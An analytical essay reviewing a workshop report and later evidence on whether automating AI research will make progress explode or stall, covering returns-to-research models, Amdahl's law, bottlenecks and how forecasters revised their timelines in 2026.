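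The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Google released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon, and AI may have helped more with those. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster. And progress might have slowed without AI, in which case AI made a real contribution even though the index stayed on its usual trend.

Motives may also have played a part. Google's October finding appears in the loss-of-control section of its safety report, where a large acceleration would have counted as a risk, but the same acceleration makes the company look good in a newspaper interview. The October finding still deserves more weight than Kavukcuoglu's claim, which came without a comparable figure, because Google DeepMind could point to an index and to other causes of Argon's high score. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*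 points out that Google has not disclosed how much of its recent models' improvement came from automated research.

Kavukcuoglu said on the company's podcast that AI agents already controlled part of the computing power for developing future Gemini models and used it to run experiments. Only the two most optimistic of Owen's interviewees had expected agents to run experiments from a researcher's description by 2029. Google DeepMind's agents seem to have reached something close to that about three years early, although Google has not said how much of the computing power they control. Kavukcuoglu acknowledged that the lab was still far from having AI develop successive models without human intervention.

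Anthropic has tested agents on work closer to a research scientist's. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to correct bad behaviour in small open models. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

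Alignment research of this kind falls outside AI R&D as Toner and colleagues define it, because it aims to make models better behaved rather than more capable. But the steps are much the same, since a researcher in either field thinks of a change to a model, tries it out and measures the effect. The study is therefore strong evidence that agents can do more than engineering, because they found better methods than human experts did.

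The agents had the advantage of working on "well-characterized" failures, so it was possible to measure whether a method had reduced them. Scientists usually have no such measure when deciding which problem to study or whether a surprising result is worth a month's work.

Agents have done worse on more open-ended research. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his colleagues gave an agent the research questions from two papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each. It ran hundreds of experiments competently, but the papers' original authors scored its work two out of six for one paper and one out of six for the other, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of an article from Nature Portfolio. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent frontier models to invent a training technique as good as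 one from a human-written paper they had never seen. The models spent thousands of dollars of computing time on experiments, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement.

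## Would automating AI research make progress explode or stall?

AI agents that run experiments competently but rarely have good ideas may be an early step toward full automation, or they may be near the limit of what can be automated. Workshop participants often talked past each other because they imagined automation differently. Toner and colleagues sorted their views into four models. In two of them, AI takes over a growing share of AI research, and progress then either explodes or fizzles out. In the other two, people remain essential, because AI cannot do some of the work or because new work for people keeps appearing. More than one model could be partly right.

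### Explosion and fizzle

In the *productivity-multiplier model*, AI at first does a small part of the work and makes research perhaps 20% more productive than with people alone. Better AI then takes on harder tasks, and research becomes 10, 100 and eventually 1,000 times as productive. Some tasks are initially hard to automate, but faster progress soon produces AI that can do them. People's involvement in the research and their understanding of it drop toward zero.

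In the fizzle version, AI also automates more and more of the work. But each improvement takes so much more research than the last that the growing AI workforce cannot keep up, and capabilities level off fairly early. The two versions differ in how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explosion may not follow even if a machine can design better machines, because the first improvement might be easy and the next one ten times harder. I. J. Good's 1964 argument for an intelligence explosion did not address this problem.

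Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson worked out when the feedback would make progress accelerate. Toner and colleagues cite their paper, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), for both versions. Eth and Davidson assume that AI can already do every task in AI research and that the amount of hardware stays fixed. Only software can then improve, including training methods, model design, data and the programs around a model.

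Their simplest example starts with one AI system that writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the system's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18, four copies need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of copies keeps growing.

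Suppose instead that the second doubling takes three papers rather than six. Two copies write them in a month and a half, and if the difficulty keeps rising at that rate, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last.

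### Why r above 1 shortens each doubling

Eth and Davidson express this with a number, *r*, for the returns to software research: how many times software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. They count software as having doubled when AI can do twice as much research on the same hardware, whether by running more copies or better ones.

If *S* is the level of software and *E* is cumulative research effort, this definition means that

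S is proportional to E^r

To double *S*, *E* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Under full automation, however, the workforce consists of AI, so every doubling of software also doubles the speed at which research gets done. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives

next doubling time ÷ last doubling time = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

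When *r* is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last. When *r* is below 1, each takes longer. Here are the results if the first doubling takes 12 months:

| r | Each doubling time, compared with the last | First four doubling times, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | the same | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 12, 24, 48, 96 |

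With *r* at 2, the doubling times shrink so fast that an infinite number of them would fit into about 41 months, which cannot happen in reality. Eth and Davidson expect *r* to fall as software approaches physical limits, but they do not know how much software can improve before then.

The paper's examples, whose figures match the formula, start with a doubling time of one month. With *r* at 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. With *r* at 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days.

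In the second example, progress fizzles, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson say this is very roughly how much the best AI systems were improving each year from better software, better hardware and higher spending combined. A fizzle could therefore include a year's worth of progress at today's speed, made by systems that can already do all AI research. An early plateau of the kind Toner and colleagues describe would require a much lower *r*, or a ceiling on what software can achieve.

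The one-month starting point is a guess. Eth and Davidson estimated that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months. A company that can train a frontier model has enough computing power to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards, and they expected that number to reach millions within a few years. With that many copies doing research, they thought the doubling time might drop to a month or two. But the first systems able to do all the research may need a lot of computation to run. If a system has to compute for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do only as much as a few thousand experts.

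### Is r above 1?

Researchers can estimate *r* before full automation by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of performance has fallen. On these figures, efficiency doubled about 1.33 times a year, while research staff at leading AI companies doubled about 1.24 times a year, giving an *r* of 1.33/1.24, or about 1.07.

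The table compares this with estimates for other kinds of software. The language-model figure comes from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Epoch AI calculated the others, which Eth and Davidson report.

| Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AI models at a fixed level of performance (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
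| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Learning by trial and error (data needed) | 1.6 | not given |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | not given |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 | not given |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | not given |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but they support an explosion less strongly than they seem to. Chess programs, logic solvers and linear programming have little in common with today's AI models, and two of the three ranges include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill blame experts' disagreement mainly on a lack of strong evidence, since studies so far have relied on flawed data and models.

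One flaw is that headcount leaves out much of what goes into research. Companies have also given their researchers far more computing power, which may explain some of the progress credited to people. Cunningham and colleagues recommend weighting each input by what companies spend on it. They cite estimates that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models and that the total stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year. If, as a rough illustration, the other two-thirds of research effort is computing power that grew at this rate, Tadepalli's estimate falls from 1.07 to about 0.85, which implies that progress would fizzle rather than explode.

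Eth and Davidson make a similar correction. They first estimate *r* at about 1 to 4, after allowing for improvements that the efficiency figures miss, such as new abilities. They then lower the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers could look for ideas that only work on larger computers, and that source of new ideas would run out on fixed hardware.

How far the true value of *r* is above 1 also matters. With *r* at 1.07, each doubling takes about 96% as long as the last. If the first took 12 months, the second would take 11.5 and the third 11. This is an explosion by definition, but for several years it would be hard to tell from steady growth. At the ends of Tadepalli's range, each doubling would take either a third less time than the last or more than twice as long.

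These estimates are about a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also asked whether the present feedback loop, with people still involved, could keep accelerating progress without growth in staff or computing power. In this loop, more capable models make research more productive, and the research produces more efficient algorithms, which make the next models more capable. They calculated that the loop would sustain itself only if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that the actual increase has been around 9% per point since the launch of coding agents.

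By that estimate, the loop was still too weak in September 2026, though Cunningham and colleagues found ample evidence that it was getting stronger. The 9% is a rough estimate, and METR's first trial showed that programmers can badly misjudge how AI affects their speed.

### Amdahl's law

The next model takes its name from a rule in computer science about how much a system gains when only some of its parts get faster. Suppose AI can do a share *p* of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and does it *s* times as fast. People do the rest at the old speed. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

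1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a research project used to take 100 days and AI can do 80 days' worth of it 100 times as fast, those 80 days shrink to 0.8, but the other 20 remain. The project now takes 20.8 days, so it runs about 4.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could run at most five times as fast.

Once AI does its share of the tasks this quickly, making it even faster barely speeds up the project, but automating more tasks speeds it up a lot. If AI worked 100 times as fast, the whole project would go 17 times as fast with 95% of the work automated and 50 times as fast with 99% automated.

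In the version Toner and colleagues describe, AI writes code and runs experiments but cannot come up with new research programmes or operate data centres. Progress continues at a manageable pace, and people stay closely involved. For research to become 1,000 times as fast, as in the explosion model, people's share of the original work would have to fall below 0.1%. An explosion is therefore compatible with Amdahl's law, and the dispute is over whether the human share will stay at around 20% or shrink to almost nothing.

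The same arithmetic applies to the software that researchers are trying to improve. Suppose a model relies on two processes that each use half of its computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by just under half. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of uneven ability to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls on the part that AI cannot improve. They think AI will probably help most where checking whether a change worked takes few resources. Some improvements also have low limits. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double that share.

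### The expanding pie

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks. In the *expanding pie model*, the list keeps growing as researchers find that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do.

Suppose AI has cut the 100-day project to 20.8 days, 20 of which are human work. Researchers now have many more results to deal with, so the project needs 20 days of new human work, such as deciding which of several hundred surprising results to follow up, and takes 40.8 days in total. AI later learns to do this new work 100 times as fast, but by then another 20 days of human work has appeared, and the project takes 41 days. AI keeps taking over tasks, but each project still needs 40 days of human work.

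The speed of research then depends on what the new work achieves. If the work is needed just to make the same advance as before, research stays at about 2.4 times its original speed. But the new work may instead make each project more ambitious. After the second round, the project contains work that would once have taken people 140 days, so it runs 3.4 times as fast as it would have without AI. After a third round, it runs 3.9 times as fast. Toner and colleagues therefore write that progress in this model may be very rapid even though people remain central to it.

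Code review already fits the pattern to some extent, since AI writes code faster and leaves people more of it to check. The model's weak point is its assumption that people will stay better than AI at whatever work appears next. Past automation of AI research created new tasks for people because the tools were narrow. A system that learns unfamiliar work as quickly as a person does could take on new tasks as soon as they appear, so the pie could expand without creating work for people.

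### Three possible bottlenecks

Toner and colleagues name three things that might hold AI research back: tasks that are hard to automate, computing power and "last-mile" data.

AI may keep improving at tasks that people can specify and grade cleanly while struggling with "messy" ones. A messy task might have vague instructions, require a lot of background knowledge, involve other people or have no clear measure of success. Choosing a research direction has most of these features. If AI cannot do such work, research can only go as fast as people can do it.

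One reply, from Eth and Davidson, is that if AI did 95% of the tasks, human researchers could all concentrate on the remaining 5%, which would get 20 times as much effort as before. But Amdahl's law caps the speedup at 20 times while 5% of the work stays human, so AI would have to take over the messy tasks as well for research to go any faster.

Tadepalli offers a more ambitious reply, that an explosion can happen even if research is never fully automated. In this model, the human share of the work keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Progress accelerates if the share of tasks AI can do and its efficiency at doing them both increase fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans hold research back. If AI only learns new tasks, it has to spread the same computing power over more of them.

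Tadepalli uses METR's *time horizon* to estimate how fast the human share is shrinking. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have doubled every four to seven months, and Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. This puts the capability counterpart to *r* at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, so efficiency looks like the tighter constraint.

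Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs come from noisy data on past progress. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

The weakest part of this reply is its assumption that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. Tadepalli used 96 tasks from METR's tests to estimate how research work divides into short and long tasks, but Toner and colleagues caution that AI tests in general contain far too few messy tasks. If a vague two-hour task is harder for AI than a well-defined two-week one, the share of work left to humans will shrink more slowly than the calculation suggests as time horizons lengthen.

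The second possible bottleneck is computing power, which companies need to run AI systems as researchers, carry out their experiments and train new models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. If a million AI researchers had to share the chips that a thousand people use now, each would get a thousandth as much computing power for experiments, and most would be waiting to run theirs.

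How much a shortage of computing power would slow AI research depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. A researcher who thinks harder might spot a flaw before running anything, or design one small experiment that answers the question as well as ten large ones. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to see how far labour and computing power can replace each other. In their baseline model the two were strong substitutes, which suggests that a shortage of chips need not stop an explosion. But they found that this conclusion depends heavily on whether progress requires experiments on models as large as the best current ones. If it does, computing power may remain a bottleneck however many AI researchers there are. Both later co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls the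 findings inconclusive.

Training time is a related problem, because a leading model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms would also make training faster. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time. If every generation trained faster than the last, the delays would keep shrinking. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. This requires efficiency gains large enough to allow both shorter training and better models, and if *r* is only slightly above 1, the gains may leave little room for shorter training.

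In practice, hardware would grow too, because more capable AI brings in revenue that companies can spend on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this wider feedback loop could sustain acceleration even if software research alone could not. The wider loop would be slower, though, and limits on electricity or capital could hold it back.

The third bottleneck is last-mile data, the information about a particular job that an AI system needs to do it well. AI companies have plenty of it for AI research, since they can record their own staff at work, but much less for farming or manufacturing. OpenAI has sent engineers to work with customers, including farmers in Iowa in a collaboration with the tractor maker John Deere. Developers can sometimes fill the gap with *synthetic data*, which is generated by AI or a simulation. This works best when they already understand the job well enough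 to tell realistic data from nonsense.

A shortage of last-mile data would not necessarily slow AI research. A company could fully automate its research and still have trouble getting the resulting systems to do useful work elsewhere.

### Would skill at AI research carry over?

Some participants thought it was obvious that AI able to do all of AI research would also succeed at many other things, such as biomedical science, running companies or persuading people. Others thought it would fall far short at these unless developers made costly efforts to gather data and adapt the AI to each field.

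Cunningham and colleagues describe the disagreement by distinguishing narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the feedback loop to continue, so AI research could accelerate without a similar acceleration in medicine or manufacturing. They think it plausible that progress would also speed up in mathematics and much of programming, where answers are easy to check. That might eventually lead to progress in fields where answers are harder to check.

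Toner and colleagues trace much of the dispute to *sample efficiency*, which is how well a system learns a new task from limited data. If a dangerous fault occurs ten times a month in a factory, a system that needs 100 examples to learn to recognise it could do so in ten months. A system that needs 100,000 examples would need more than 800 years, or would have to rely on simulated faults. People often learn from a handful of cases, and AI that did the same could enter new fields quickly.

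AI researchers try to improve sample efficiency, which helps the case for broad effects. An automated research effort could work on it directly, and any success would help in every field where data is scarce. But nobody knows how much improvement is possible. A company might also get better results by training on the huge amounts of data it already has about AI research, which would not help the factory.

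The other main issue is *serial experimentation*. In many fields even the best experts cannot solve a problem by thought alone and must use the result of each experiment to plan the next. A plant breeder who needs ten generations of a crop that grows once a year needs ten years. A thousand AI breeders could compare many more plants in each generation, but they would still have to wait for one generation to grow before planting the next. Most experiments in AI research run on computers, so a system could become excellent at that work without ever having to wait for a slow physical process like crop growth.

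There are ways to shorten the wait. Robots already learn many tasks in simulation, and "self-driving labs" in materials science run physical experiments automatically. Better reasoning might also reduce the number of attempts by helping a system learn more from each result. But simulation only helps when it is accurate, and making it accurate can require the experiments it was meant to replace. Toner and colleagues say it is unclear how well these approaches will work in different fields.

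If AI needs a lot of new data or many rounds of trial and error in each field, large effects outside AI companies will lag behind the automation of research inside them. Toner and colleagues write that this lag could give governments and others time to respond. Officials could see what the new systems could do, and prepare, before those systems transformed industries or armed forces.

The lag would probably be uneven. Finding and exploiting software flaws draws on many of the same skills as AI research, and attackers can test their ideas on a computer within minutes. Slow clinical trials might hold back AI's effects on medicine for years without delaying cyberattacks. Governments would also have to know that the lag had begun. Toner and colleagues warn that research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside the company.

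## How did the reports handle forecasts that participants disagreed on?

Toner and colleagues sorted the participants with strong views into two clusters and traced each cluster's forecast to assumptions about how AI research works, without trying to decide which forecast is right. One cluster expects rapid progress that ends in *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than humans in all domains. The other expects slower progress and a plateau at which AI still falls short of people in at least some key areas.

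The 2026 report doesn't give any participant's probability of an intelligence explosion or date for full automation. This was probably deliberate, since participants ranked possible indicators during the workshop and CSET could presumably have collected forecasts just as easily.

CSET's summary of the 2023 roundtable handled disagreement more simply. It grouped participants' comments by theme, such as the coming extensions of language models or the limits of evaluations. Where only some participants held a view, it did not explain what the others thought or why. That mattered less in 2023 because participants mostly discussed abilities that might arrive within a few years and broadly agreed about the direction, whereas disagreement was one of the main reasons for meeting in 2025.

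### Why the organisers avoided dates and odds

A few weeks before the workshop, Helen Toner published a talk about such disputes, *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, on her newsletter, Rising Tide. She set aside two popular topics as less productive: when AI will match people across most tasks, and P(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. She proposed narrower questions instead, including how far current methods can go and how much AI can improve AI.

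The argument for narrower questions is that a date alone doesn't show the reasoning behind it. Two people might both expect full automation in 2035, one because they think current methods need a breakthrough first and the other because they expect chips to be scarce. A breakthrough next year should change the first person's forecast but not the second's.

Toner said on a February 2026 episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, that she held the workshop to take the idea of self-improving AI beyond Silicon Valley and to find out why informed people disagree about it. She identified two core disagreements. The first is whether AI will eventually do everything that human researchers do. A star researcher might direct a fleet of AI researchers, but if that person has to digest and think through all their results, the most extreme feedback loop cannot occur.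 The second is how soon further bottlenecks would slow progress if AI did replace all human researchers.

This is useful to officials because experts may dismiss an explosion for different reasons, and different evidence would prove each of them wrong. One may think people will always be needed, while another thinks computing power will run short.

### Views that fit neither cluster

In the same interview, Toner described progress as an S-curve, which starts slowly, becomes steep and then levels off. People can disagree about how long the slow start lasts, how steep the middle is and how high the ceiling is. She found that most people expected either a short start, a steep climb and a high ceiling, or a long start, a gradual climb and a low ceiling.

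If each of the three points has two possible answers, there are eight combinations, and the two camps hold only two of them. Toner thought others deserved more attention, such as a steep climb to a low ceiling or a gradual climb to a high one. CSET left the S-curve out of its report.

Toner's own view is among those that fit neither cluster well. One cluster expects superintelligence, and the other expects AI to fall short of people in key areas. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, suggested that AI might level off somewhat above human ability, without becoming godlike, and still transform the world. Toner called this "pretty close to my default expectation" and joked that the workshop had included the position because she was there. The clusters may well describe the participants with the strongest views, but readers could easily take them for the only two possibilities.

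The slow-progress cluster has a similar problem. Toner and colleagues cite Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* as an example. But in a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their slow timelines do not depend on capabilities stalling. They expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because companies have to build products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change.

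Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement will produce superintelligence, but someone could accept that AI research is about to speed up enormously and still agree with most of what they say about society. The cluster combines a forecast about capabilities with a forecast about effects, and measuring research speed can test only the forecast about capabilities.

They also warn against looking for a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*, because they regard the two as coherent worldviews and think that mixing parts of them risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". This may be true of whole accounts of how technology changes society, but it is a weaker objection to Toner's S-curve, because progress can be fast for a time and still level off before it reaches a high level.

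### How each side can explain contrary evidence

The report's main finding about the dispute is that it will be hard to settle with evidence in advance. Toner and colleagues found that both clusters rely on assumptions that let them explain a surprise as a temporary departure from what they expected.

One example is that the leading models of the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress can take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, since people find the task easy. Someone who expects fast progress can blame the software that connects the model to the computer, and take the failure as a reason to expect a jump in performance once that software improves.

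The other example is the growing share of research tasks that AI can do, which seems to be evidence for fast progress. Someone who expects fast progress thinks each newly automated task will help automate the next. A sceptic can reply that the tasks AI has taken over are unusually easy to describe and grade. If the remaining tasks are different in kind, rapid progress through the easy ones just means reaching the next obstacle sooner. The absence of an obstacle so far doesn't do much to settle the disagreement either, because there may be no obstacle, or it may not have begun to matter.

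Toner had found the same pattern in reactions to METR's chart of time horizons in spring 2025. Some people extended the line and expected AI to do month-long tasks by 2030. Others objected that a 50% success rate is too low for most practical work, that the tasks came from software and reasoning, and that they lacked the context of a real job. Toner thought both readings were partly true.

Another disagreement is over why self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor note that safety limited how quickly developers could expand testing on real roads, and they infer that AI will face similar delays wherever mistakes have serious consequences. AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, responds in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. The group therefore attributes the delay to how much data current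 AI needs, and it expects that need to shrink.

The two sides disagree even about how fast AI is spreading through the economy now. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that as more evidence appears, "each side seems to be getting more certain of their interpretation".

### Are the views untestable?

Probability theory makes the difficulty more exact. Evidence should change the odds between two views as follows:

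new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if progress is fast ÷ probability of the evidence if progress is slow)

Suppose an official considers the fast and slow views equally likely, then observes something that had a 60% chance under the fast view. If it had a 50% chance under the slow view, the odds become 1.2 to 1 in favor of the fast view, and the official's confidence in that view rises from 50% to about 55%. If it had a 5% chance under the slow view, the odds become 12 to 1 and confidence rises to about 92%.

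Explaining evidence away means changing the second probability after seeing the evidence. A sceptic who would have said 5% beforehand thinks of a reason to have expected the observation and raises the figure to 50%. Someone who expects fast progress can do the same with evidence of slow progress. So part of the problem is how people use evidence, and they could reduce it by writing down what they expect before they see the results.

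The mouse-and-keyboard dispute shows that at least some of these explanations can be proven wrong. The people who blamed the software would have been mistaken if the software had improved and models had remained just as clumsy. But by 2026, control of desktops and browsers had become a common tool for AI agents, which favours their explanation.

So the views can be tested, but only slowly. That may not help a government much, because if the decisive evidence is that research has already accelerated tenfold, there will be hardly any time left to prepare. Toner and colleagues say only that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out "in advance", which is a weaker claim than saying that nobody can ever know.

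### The search for an early disagreement

An obvious way to test the disagreement earlier is to find the first event that the two sides predict differently. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, tried this at the workshop. According to Toner's account on Cognitive Revolution, Carlini, Kapoor, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued so intensely in the opening session that they continued through the coffee break. Carlini kept asking the others when their predictions would first differ.

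The meeting was held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Toner felt free to tell this story because the exchange had led to a public essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025. Carlini wrote the first draft, and Larsen revised it with Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, also of *AI 2027*, and with Kapoor and Narayanan. They write that they had looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and "were all quite surprised when the effort failed".

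Toner called this "kind of a bummer". If both sides expect much the same in 2026 and 2027, events in those years cannot show which side is right about later years.

The essay lists eleven points of agreement. The first five are mostly forecasts, and many of them depend on *strong AGI*, which means AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, including learning and adapting to new work. Both sides expected AI to be a "normal technology" until strong AGI arrives, which they thought would probably not happen before 2029. They thought automating part of AI research would speed up the whole, but not dramatically, because something else would become the bottleneck. They also expected that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI would not be able to "independently discover new science".

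They also agreed that AI might outscore the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 yet fail at ordinary tasks. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris.

The other six points concern safety and policy. Both sides think that making AI behave as people intend is an unsolved problem, and that current AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They want more transparency from developers, independent audits and more expertise in government. They generally welcome AI's spread through the economy. Both agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an explosion will happen.

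Some of this agreement is limited. Both sides accept that strong AGI within a decade would not be a normal technology, but Narayanan and Kapoor say its arrival would mean their own view had failed. The two sides also expect similar benchmark scores but draw different conclusions from them. The *AI 2027* forecasters consider some benchmarks important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated. Narayanan and Kapoor think a model can get a superhuman score on a programming test without being able to replace programmers, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

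The agreement that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 was fragile from the start, because the *AI 2027* forecasters accepted it "only barely". The table shows each forecaster's median forecast, the year by which they thought strong AGI had an even chance of arriving.

| Forecaster | Median when *AI 2027* came out (April 2025) | Median in the essay (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
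| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

All three had moved their dates later during 2025, towards the slower view, so the two sides were unusually close when the joint essay appeared.

### New science, two years early

The forecast about scientific discovery was the first to look wrong. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Bauschard (2026) recounts in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* that Anthropic and OpenAI also published proofs of VP ≠ VNP within five hours of each other that week. This 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory implies that some algebraic calculations can never be done efficiently. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that AI wrote both proofs.

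This may refute the forecast, depending partly on what "independently" means, which the essay does not define. The Riemann proof doesn't clearly count as independent, because a mathematician worked on it with Claude. The VP ≠ VNP proofs are a stronger case. If AI only has to produce the proof, the forecast failed more than two years before its date, but it may still hold if AI must also choose the problem without being asked.

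The forecast could also be defended on the grounds that mathematics is not quite science. A computer can check a proof, whereas a new drug needs trials. Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument concerns feedback from the real world, which mathematics hardly needs, so great success in mathematics is compatible with their view. But they could have exempted mathematics in their essay if they had expected this success, and they did not. The forecast is best judged wrong about mathematics and still open for experimental science.

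### The forecasters change their minds

In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic that tested the agreement about the speed of research. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This is consistent with multiplying speedups, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.74. At that rate, a year of work achieves what once took about 20 months. The uncertainty is large, because the same calculation gives about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 at the high end.

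The joint essay didn't say how large a speedup would count as "dramatic", so Kapoor and Narayanan could say that 1.7 times as fast doesn't. The AI Futures Project had published numerical forecasts, which show how surprised it was. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November.

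After METR's report, the contributors sharply shortened their forecasts. They all now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At roughly that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. The contributors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

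They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement, with no further acceleration, gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Extending the productivity gains that staff report from AI gives mid-2028. The median was February 2027 when they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate. Most of these methods rely on recent data from the same few companies, so they are not fully independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

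The new forecasts moved earlier, reversing the drift of 2025. In Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), the *AI 2027* authors' dates for AI that beats top human experts fall between September 2027 and September 2028. That milestone is close to strong AGI, so one side has now abandoned the view, which both sides had shared for a year, that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

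The group's record gives reason to think its forecasts could be too fast or too slow. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. But by their reading of METR's report, AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario by November. The group was responding to evidence when it changed its dates this much in three months, but its current dates could easily move as far again.

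Forecasts that rely on METR's report are also hard to check, because they depend on evidence that outsiders can't examine. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted what METR considered its most useful evidence, supposedly because it could help competitors. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. This doesn't show that METR was wrong. METR had spent three months inside the company, which gave it a much better view than outsiders have, and it stated wide uncertainty.

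### Who was persuaded

Some people did change their minds, contrary to a strict reading of CSET's finding. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030, citing METR's report and AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to check. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects more examples of people who shortened their forecasts, and has a section on the many remaining sceptics.

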